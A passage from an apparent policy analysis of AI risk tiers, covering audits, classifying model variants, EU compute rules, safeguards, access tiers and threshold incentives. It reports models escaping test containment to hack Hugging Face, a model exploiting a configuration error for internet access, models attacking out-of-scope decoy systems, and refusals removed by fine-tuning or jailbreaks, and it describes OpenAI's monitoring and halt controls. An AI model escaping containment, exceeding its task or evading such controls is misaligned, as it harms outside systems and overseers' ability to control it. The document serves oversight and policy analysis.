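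Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can support. The first reflects the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as a whole. The paper recommends that the leading companies reach this level soon, and it is probably the lowest level at which an outsider could properly dispute a rating. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

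The proposal answers several objections to embedded assessors. Auditors would disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so companies could not shop for a lenient firm. A separate body would oversee the auditors. Audit findings would lapse when important assumptions stopped being true, so a company could not rely on last year's audit after an update made a model much better at hacking. But companies would still assign the tiers unless a law or contract made the auditor's conclusion binding.

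Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only once a year. Astra went from a doubtful case to a Critical one in 25 days, so an auditor would usually review a rating long after release. A company that expects a review may still document its reasons. But if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, a vague threshold will leave little to dispute.

Two California bills from 2025 would have helped create a profession of outside checkers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers, which would have given those developers some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. A certifier could have influenced tiers by refusing to certify developers that underrated their models, but certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would have set up a public register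 of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. It could have made auditors more trustworthy, but it would not have given them any say over a model's tier.

Courts can act after a company has made a wrong decision. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that its response to the attack was extensive and transparent, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

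A successful lawsuit could influence later ratings even if the judge never considered a tier. In the invented example, the developer bore a tenth of the harm and broke even at an 83% chance of danger. If it expected courts to make it pay for half of the harm, the safeguards would avert $300 million of its own losses, and the break-even probability would fall to about 17%. With a 25% chance of danger, it would then choose the higher tier out of self-interest.

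### Whose definitions outsiders use

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had stronger powers than any private assessor. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena argues that access will not be enough while providers write many of the criteria. An outside expert who must apply a developer's definition of Critical may confirm that a model falls below it without asking whether the definition is too lenient. Developers also decide when to stop testing and which results count as conclusive.

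She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make such judgements. Each provider would record what it decided and why, but the list wouldn't dictate the decision. OpenAI would record, for instance, that it counted refusals as successes, and officials could compare that choice with its competitors'. Someone who wants binding standards will find this weak, since a company could disclose a bad choice and keep it. Martino Lena replies that it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast.

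The list would be more useful for assigning tiers if companies also had to record the probability of danger at which they would choose the higher tier. An assessor could then compare that figure with the evidence for a particular model, and the public could object to the figure. Without a recorded figure, a company can treat a 25% chance of danger as too high for one model and acceptable for the next.

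The burden of proof also determines how much outsiders can achieve with limited access. If a developer has to show that its model is below a threshold, it must produce an argument and evidence, which a small outside team can check for flaws. If outsiders have to show that the model is above the threshold, they need the model, good tools and months of work, and the developer decides whether they get the model and often how long they have.

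## Deciding when a variant or an update needs its own classification

In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking ability. In August it updated the model under the same name and published a separate safety card for the update. That month it also released GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training in security work. Someone had to decide whether the July rating covered the updated Sol or Cyber.

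A developer can get a weak model classified and then train it to attack networks, so some changes need a new classification. If every change needed one, testers would spend most of their time on trivial updates.

### What each kind of change does

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of data. Quantisation means storing a model's parameters less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Distillation means training a new model, called the student, to learn from another model, called the teacher. The table gives the usual effects, most of which have exceptions.

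| Change | Capability | Training compute | Version name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model in the same release | Lower, but possibly still above a threshold | Usually lower | Same number, different second name |
| Update by the developer | Rises or falls, usually a little | Rises with any extra training | Often the same |
| New tools or more time to think | Can rise a lot | No change | Often the same |
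| Fine-tuning for a speciality | Rises in that field, can fall elsewhere | Usually rises by a small fraction | Often a new suffix, such as "Cyber" |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Rises or falls, and refusals may disappear | Usually rises by a small fraction | Whatever that company chooses |
| Distillation | The student gains some of the teacher's ability | Often far below the teacher's | Often unrelated to the teacher's |
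| Quantisation | Usually falls a little | Almost no change | Often the same |
| Different safeguards | No change in the trained model | No change | Sometimes new |

New tools are the clearest case where both compute and the version name fail to show a change in capability, because a model that gets a web browser and a command line can do much more with the same parameters. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) treat tools and better prompts as changes around the model rather than to the model itself. That is a sensible definition, but an attacker uses the model and the tools together, so a capability test has to include the tools that users will have.

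Variants that differ only in thinking time are easier to classify. OpenAI reports in its card for the August update that it tests capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, so one rating can cover every lower setting.

Updates under an unchanged name make old test results harder to interpret. In an earlier card for the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI explains that it continually changes its models, and that its comparison scores come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, singles out OpenAI's frequent updates as a reason it is getting harder to tell a new model from a modified one.

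### Version numbers against cyber ratings

OpenAI's releases allow a direct test of sorting by generation because the company rates its models' hacking ability on one scale, while Anthropic has no formal threshold for it. The ratings below come mostly from OpenAI's safety reports, including the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes that model as the first general-purpose one with safeguards for High cyber capability. The two 2025 models must have been below High, since GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that OpenAI treated as High.

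| Model | Release | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | High |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 August 2026 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | No published rating found |
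| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | Critical |

The result depends on what counts as a generation. The next table shows the results of testing three rules for defining one on the eight models with a known rating. It leaves out any model with no earlier model from which to take its tier.

| Rule | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first model with the same whole number (5 or 6) | 2 of 6 | 4 | 0 |
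| Copy the previous rated model | 5 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy the first model with exactly the same number | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the whole-number rule, GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, would have received GPT-5's rating and stayed below High. Copying the previous rating is more accurate, but it misclassifies GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, the two models that crossed a threshold. It is therefore of little use for assigning stricter duties, because it fails when a model becomes more dangerous.

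All the wrong ratings are too low because capability rose over time and these rules rely on earlier ratings. A regulator could instead give every model the highest rating in its whole-number generation. That would be right for six of the eight models and too strict for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but nobody could have applied it in August 2025, when no model in the series had reached High.

Copying the classification of a model with the same exact version number worked well, but on very little evidence. Both successes were specialised versions of the model whose classification was copied, so they share its training as well as its number. The cheaper GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.2 Sol also shared their flagships' cyber ratings. GPT-6 Sol would be a useful further test, because it is weaker than Astra. In biology the rule has already failed once. Anthropic applied its stricter standard to Claude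 Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, so copying the flagship's classification would have been too strict for Sonnet 4.

Under the exact-number rule, OpenAI would also still have had to test six of the eight rated models, because each was the first in the table with its number. Some numbers don't identify a family. The GPT-5.4 card says there was never a GPT-5.3 Thinking, and compares the new model with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

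Eight models from one company are a small sample, and the comparison checks version numbers against OpenAI's judgement, not against real attacks. The ratings are also coarse. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in three months. Both models were rated below High, so the rule counts as right for the second model despite the large difference in ability.

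### One trained model, two products

Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. A user may get help from one product that the other refuses, but the model is equally capable in both. A thief who copied the parameters would get the same model from either product.

The capability tier should therefore apply to the trained model, and both products should inherit it. If Anthropic could put the better-protected product in a lower tier because of its safeguards, the lower tier might no longer require those safeguards. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider likewise cannot get a model out of the systemic-risk class because of its safeguards, although they count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

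The two products still need separate decisions about who may use them, since a company may reasonably sell one to the public and offer the other only to vetted customers. But officials can cause problems by mistaking a product for the model. The American export directive of June 2026 named both Mythos and Fable. If it had named only one, foreigners could still have used the same trained model under the other name, though with different safeguards.

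OpenAI's cyber models are a less clear case because the company changed the parameters as well as the safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with the outer safeguards switched off for approved defenders. Nearly all of that gap seems to come from Cyber refusing less often. Tests of skill gave mixed results. Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks in one test, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity in another. Sol did better on a harder attack test with the standard limit of 300 turns, and on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI believes Sol did better on the second test because Cyber sometimes wrote shorter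 reports. OpenAI tested Cyber before release and rated it High, like Sol.

GPT-6 Cyber relates to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one test of remote attacks, while Astra refused all of them. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* gives results from other tests.

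| Test | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, attack scenarios solved at least once | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| ExploitGym, turning known flaws into working attacks | 48.45% | 42.43% |
| SEC-Bench Pro, flaws in browser engines | 87.02% | 85.38% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 90 of 288 | 96 of 288 |

The extra training made the model somewhat better at most of these tasks and slightly worse at one, so giving both models the same rating is reasonable. A tester who used only the remote-attack test and counted refusals as failures would have concluded that Astra could not hack.

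Training can also change what a model does without permission. In a test that included decoy systems outside the assignment and gave no explicit safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 49.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Cyber in 5.51% and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to Atom Heart Magazine. GPT-5.6 Cyber is far less likely than Sol to attack something it was not asked to, even though it is far more willing to hack on request. The two have the same rating, so customers can learn about this difference only from the test results.

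### The European one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines treat changes by the original provider differently from changes by anyone else. A model's life begins with its foundational pre-training run on a large amount of data, and any changes the provider makes afterwards, before or after release, are part of the same model. Under this reading, GPT-6 Cyber would count as the same model as Astra if OpenAI made it without a new such run. The provider must still assess the model's risk throughout its life, including before key decisions.

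A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is hard to judge, so the guidelines offer a calculation as an indication of whether the change is significant.

1. Estimate the compute used for the modification.
2. Divide it by the training compute of the original model.
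3. If the result is more than one third, treat the modified model as new and the modifier as its provider.
4. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23.
5. If the original had systemic risk, presume that the new model has high-impact capabilities, and notify the Commission.

If the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 10^26 FLOP to modify it before crossing the threshold, but a company that cannot find out is held to a fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is thirty times lower. In cases like this, large developers can make things harder for their customers by keeping the training figure secret.

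The Commission chose a relative measure because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed number would have been easier to reach with large models than with small ones. The Commission admits that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses adapt existing models and should not have to take on all the duties for a small change.

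That is a fair reason for a high threshold, since a firm that trains a model on its own product catalogue should not have to repeat the developer's weapons tests. But compute measures the amount of training, not its purpose, so training on the catalogue could take as many operations as training to write malware. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could still find that a modification using little compute made a significant difference.

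### Distillation and the missing compute

Distillation poses a different problem because the student may have its own parameters and training run. A provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute used to generate the student's training text, including text it discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible.

For example, suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters (10^12) generates a trillion tokens. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 50 billion parameters on that text takes another 3 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^12). The total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the European threshold, even if the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student learned much of the teacher's hacking ability.

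If the teacher instead generates ten trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth, the total rises to about 2 × 10^25, and the law presumes that the student has high-impact capabilities. If all that text is publicly accessible, the total that counts falls to 3 × 10^23. The training data and the student could be the same in both cases.

These rules make training compute a poor guide to the capability of distilled models, but there are good reasons for them. Nobody can reliably separate public machine-written text from the rest of the internet, and counting the teacher's training for every student would bring in thousands of harmless models. The version name is no better as a guide, because another company can give its student any name. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing attempts by outside groups to distil its models, and those groups are unlikely to name the teacher, so only a test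 of the student would show what it had learned.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing what the two models do. Unlike the one-third rule, their method would work equally well for a new version from the original provider. Their preferred measure is a capability profile, which gives a model a level in each of four cognitive domains, based on how difficult a task it can handle. The distance between the original model and the modified one is

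d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

where o is the original's level in a domain and m is the modified model's. If the original has invented levels of 4.0, 3.5, 4.2 and 3.8, and the modified model has 4.1, 3.5, 4.9 and 3.8, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.8. The modified model counts as new if the distance exceeds a limit. The paper does not propose a limit, because it regards this as a choice for policymakers.

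Adding up the differences across abilities helps track a model that changes in small steps. If no ability rises in one step and falls in another, the distances of the steps add up to the total distance from the original. A developer then cannot hide a large change by dividing it into ten small ones, as long as someone keeps a running total.

The second measure compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

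CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would be expected to agree. If the expected agreement is 0.6 and the observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is 0.5. Identical, fully confident models score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. A modified model would count as new if its score against the original fell below a limit.

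The paper favors capability profiles because general-purpose models do many things, and a profile captures broad changes. It acknowledges that a profile would not count a model as new if it had improved at only a few specific tasks. This is a weakness for risk tiers, since breaking into networks could be one of those tasks. CAPA can focus on a single field if its questions do, so it would be more useful to a regulator worried about hacking, though choosing the right answer is not the same as carrying out an attack.

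Both measures require testing, so the paper also describes how to find a cheaper substitute for each common kind of change.

1. List quantities that describe the change, such as compute, the amount of data or the size of the adjustment to the parameters.
2. Design experiments that vary these quantities.
3. Run the experiments on a set of models.
4. Measure how far each capability profile moves.
5. If the quantities predict the movement well enough, set limits on them that match the limit on the profile.

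For quantisation, researchers could store each parameter of several models in 8, 6 and then 4 bits and measure how much ability the models lose. The Commission's guidelines cite no experiment to support the one-third rule, although the Commission expects a modification of that size to make a significant difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one, so the same compute could erase an ability or barely improve it. A single fraction is therefore unlikely to suit every case.

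### A fine-tune that removes refusals

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. They fine-tune it on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies with dangerous requests, and it stops refusing them. The fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP (6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^7).

The one-third threshold for this model is 10^25 FLOP, more than 400,000 times the compute the person used, so the person does not become a provider under that test. The Commission could still decide that the systemic risk had changed significantly. It would then have to enforce duties against someone who may be anonymous and outside Europe.

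The capability profile would not identify the model as new either. The model has the same knowledge as before, so the distance between its old and new profiles is close to zero. CAPA would also miss the change, even though the model now answers questions it used to refuse, because the recommended calculation divides the probability of each option by the total probability of all the options. This leaves out any probability assigned to other responses.

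On a question with two options, the original model might refuse with a probability of 98%, choose A with 1.6% and choose B with 0.4%. Dividing the probabilities of A and B by their 2% total gives 80% and 20%. If the fine-tuned model never refuses and gives A 80% and B 20%, CAPA treats the two models' answers as identical.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities (what it tends to do) can change its risk while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to later work. A simple version would measure how often each model completes a fixed set of dangerous requests. That figure was 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.0% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

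A model fine-tuned to stop refusing requests does not necessarily belong in a higher capability tier. If the developer tested the original without its refusals, the existing rating already covers everything the new version can do. If the developer counted refusals as inability, the original rating was too low, and the fine-tuning only exposed the mistake. The change in behaviour is a reason to review safeguards and access, which is a separate decision from assigning the tier.

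The guidelines also give the original developer a reason to test this way. They justify the one-third threshold partly on the grounds that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. But the developer can foresee that someone will remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so it should include that in its own assessment.

### When to test again

Most variants could start in the tier of the model they came from. GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber both ended up in their parent's tier. A distilled model would start in its teacher's tier if the teacher is known, and a rule-out test could quickly clear a weak one. The developer would have to provide evidence to move a variant to a lower tier, but would not have to repeat every test just because the name had changed.

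A variant or update that inherits the original model's tier can be classified too low if it adds a dangerous ability. The developer should test again after training a model on material from a dangerous field, or after giving it tools that the last test did not include. A model just below a threshold needs a new test after a smaller change than a model far below it does, so a fixed fraction of training compute is a poor trigger for retesting all models.

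For routine updates, the developer can run a short set of hacking and biology tests and repeat the full set when the scores have risen by a fixed amount. It has to measure that rise from the last version that had the full tests, not from the previous update. Suppose a score rises by 2 points a month and the trigger is a rise of more than 5 points. Month-to-month comparisons would never trigger the full tests, even though the score rises 24 points in a year, while comparisons with the last fully tested version would trigger them every third month. The developer also has to record which snapshot it tested, because all twelve monthly updates may have the same version name.

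## Attaching safeguards to each tier

A risk tier protects people only if it requires the developer to do something. Companies attach four kinds of duties to their tiers: limits on misuse, protection against theft, monitoring, and restrictions on who may use the model. Limits on misuse include refusals by the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous answers. Monitoring covers what users ask for and what the model does on its own.

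These safeguards work against different threats. Refusals can stop a customer who wants malware, but a thief who copies the model can train them away. Encrypting the model's files can prevent that theft but not misuse by customers. Neither safeguard does much to stop a model that attacks a computer system while pursuing a harmless goal. That risk requires monitoring the model and limiting what it can reach.

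OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows some safeguards to substitute for others. To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses reliably, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced hacking requests, so for that model OpenAI has to rely mostly on monitoring and on trustworthy users.

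### Duties by level

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The details vary by type of danger.

| Danger | Duties at High | Duties at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Protection against theft, and misuse safeguards before release | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
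| Hacking | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Protection against theft | The same halt |

Before release, OpenAI writes a report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each and the evidence that those safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

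Under OpenAI's first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company could release a model if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and keep developing it if that risk was high or lower. The current version rates capability first and assesses the safeguards separately. This is an improvement because good filters no longer lower a model's rating, and nobody has to rate the model again when a filter fails.

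Anthropic once had a similar scheme, where crossing a threshold automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy loosened that link in February 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 safeguards still apply across Anthropic's models, and protections against theft must now also guard against the company's own staff. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, can each block a big advance in capability. Thezvi reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also covers a review before internal deployment, isolated environments for training and testing, and classifiers that block actions by models its staff are using.

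Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low, before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. For critical levels in AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal use. OpenAI's extra requirement for internal use at its High level covers hacking rather than AI research, so a model that mainly speeds up AI research could face a review for internal use at Google DeepMind but only protection against theft at OpenAI.

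### Why release is too late to start

The two models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal testing. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a duty that started at release would never have applied to it.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Any serious capability test requires removing safeguards that would protect outsiders, so testers have to rely on containment instead. In this case, the models escaped containment by finding an unknown flaw in the software separating them from the internet.

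Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them at the stage where the attack happened. Its policy required protection against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment of a High model, but a test may not count as deployment. OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal coding agents and its largest training runs, and did not cover every run where a model could use tools.

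A legislator could therefore have duties start at different times for different risks. If the model itself can do the harm, duties should start when it first gets tools or a network connection, regardless of who will eventually use it. For misuse by customers, release is still a reasonable starting point, since there are no customers before then. Duties to prevent theft should start as soon as there are files worth stealing.

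### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, though the attack had made them more urgent.

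OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, with the strictest controls for Astra and its cyber models. It also built a new monitoring system that works in stages. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

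An hour may be too long for a model that can hack quickly. The new isolation was also incomplete. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order, but people still need time to decide whether to give it.

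On 18 November OpenAI published a scheme that ties safeguards to three stages in a model's life. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage.

| Stage | What happens | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring, with no live internet access during frontier training |
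| Internal use | Employees use the model for practical work, which can involve company code and the wider internet | The model's alignment, controls on what it can do, and monitoring whenever it uses tools |
| External use | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, controls and monitoring in most settings |

The order makes sense because developers know least about a new model's behaviour while they are training it, so they should rely on containment rather than on the model behaving well. The scheme also adds a check between training and internal use, which a release-based rule lacks. But the company does the reviews itself, and the post says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results. Outsiders can't yet tell what evidence would make a model fail.

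### Tiers of access

A dangerous capability can be useful to some people, so developers increasingly offer the same model on different terms. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning to give cyberdefence workers enhanced capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*, and its Daybreak programme now does this. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work first, then vetted defenders in a group called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers would get a version that refuses such work, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky would get one that refuses even more. Members of the separate Daybreak Red group can apply for GPT-6 Cyber.

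Anthropic's Project Glasswing applied the same idea to Mythos Preview, which the company gave selected organisations to find and fix flaws in important software. Both programmes give defenders time to repair systems before attackers get an equally capable model. They also leave a private company to decide which hospitals, banks and governments get that time.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (MAIAM) would give this decision to public bodies. It sorts models into three tiers by who may use them.

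| Tier | Intended use | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching and training, with deliberately limited capability | Anyone, anonymously if they like, and open weights are appropriate |
| AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations only, with full records and no downloadable weights |

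An independent evaluation body would score each model on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The model would be placed in the highest tier that any of these scores indicates. For autonomy, the paper suggests a scale from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start copies of other agents. A model of moderate ability would therefore move towards the top tier if it could act for long periods without approval.

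Taking the highest score prevents a developer from hiding a dangerous ability behind a harmless purpose, but it also puts some weak systems in the top tier. The paper places anything offered for operational use in aviation or finance there, which would include a simple program that checks aircraft maintenance records. Laws on high-risk uses already cover such programs, and restricting who may download them would not make flying safer.

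The proposal also has trouble with open-weight models. If people can remove a model's safeguards, the proposal would narrow access to the model or provisionally place it in the next tier up. The paper cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. If the same is true of most open-weight models, the proposal could restrict or move up many of the teaching models that the paper wants to keep open. Exempting models that would be harmless without safeguards would fix the problem.

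### How well the limits hold

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users find it harder than before to get forbidden help. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company still shouldn't rely on refusals alone, because ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). This is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, since real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals.

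Outside testers have broken the combined defences. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for similar vulnerabilities in its biological weapons classifiers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company also built an automated attacker and compared it with the bug bounties it had run from April to September. Anthropic wanted the attacker to match or exceed the combined findings of hundreds of participants, and said in October that it had met this goal. Finding more vulnerabilities lets the company fix more of them, but the result doesn't measure how many remain.

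Much less is known about the vetting. Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it turns away, how often the wrong person gets control of an approved account, or how quickly it notices. Jailbreak tests don't measure how well vetting works, because an approved user of a cyber model doesn't need a jailbreak. Claims that restricted access keeps attackers out therefore rest mainly on the companies' assurances and on the absence of a publicly known disaster.

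Vetting users also doesn't change how the model behaves. In an OpenAI test based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The older model would still need monitoring and a closed test environment, even with a trustworthy user.

### A cost jump at one line

When expensive duties all start at one threshold, a developer can gain by staying just below it. In a hypothetical case, a model earns its developer $2 million for every point it scores on a hacking test, and safeguards costing $50 million become compulsory at 60 points. At 59 points, the developer earns $118 million. At 60, it earns $120 million but pays $50 million for safeguards, leaving $70 million. The model would have to score more than 84 points for the developer to make more than it did at 59.

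If the developer responds by removing hacking material from the training data, the rule has worked, because the model is less dangerous. But the developer could also keep the dangerous model and test it less thoroughly, so that it scores 59 instead of 70. This takes less work and is harder for outsiders to detect. Nobody appears to have publicly caught a developer doing this with a capability threshold, but weak elicitation would look much like an honest test of a weak model.

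A regulator can reduce the incentive by phasing in the duties. If the same $50 million of safeguards were phased in evenly between 40 and 80 points, each point would cost $1.25 million and earn $2 million, so a company would never profit from holding back. In practice, the duties can't rise that smoothly, because a company can't encrypt a tenth of a model and tests can't reliably distinguish 61 points from 60. Two or three steps may be the best a regulator can do, perhaps with theft protection first, then monitoring, then vetted access.

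The jump also shrinks after a company's first High model. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases should need few new ones. The full cost then falls mainly on a developer's first High model, and is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Some costs recur with every model, including monitoring, which OpenAI estimates takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

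OpenAI's steepest jump in safeguards is in AI self-improvement, where its framework requires only protection against theft at High but a halt to development at Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra is already High in this area, so the next threshold for its successors separates a fairly light requirement from the most demanding one in the policy. OpenAI evaluators who think a later model is borderline will know that their answer could halt development.

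### A top tier without a standard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share. A tier that only requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding what those safeguards should be. A developer that reaches such a condition has to invent them while its newest model is on hold and its competitors keep working.

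In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after finding that it could not rule out that level for Astra, it was still rewriting the document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and declared in the same post that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The post describes what the safeguards must prevent but gives no passing threshold that could be applied by another company or to a later model.

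OpenAI halted training only in part, delaying its largest planned run until 28 August but continuing smaller runs under stricter controls. It could argue that the duty to halt began only with the final rating, by which time it had the new safeguards in place. That is a fair reading of the text, and it means the policy's strictest duty may never have applied in full to the first model that reached the tier.

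TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) notes that Anthropic had detailed measures for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but deliberately kept ASL-4 and above vague until it knew how capabilities would develop. In version 3.0 of its policy, the company dropped its promise to stop training automatically when safeguards were not ready. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* and others report that it did so partly because it no longer wanted to be the only company to stop.

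Leaving the safeguards for a Critical model blank was excusable, because anyone who had written them in detail in 2023 would have been guessing and might have required the wrong ones. But a company that can end its own halt by writing a standard has a reason to write an easy one. It would be safer to specify in advance what the developer must prove and who must accept the proof. For example, the developer might have to prove that the model can't leave its test environment even when it tries. The methods could then change with the technology.

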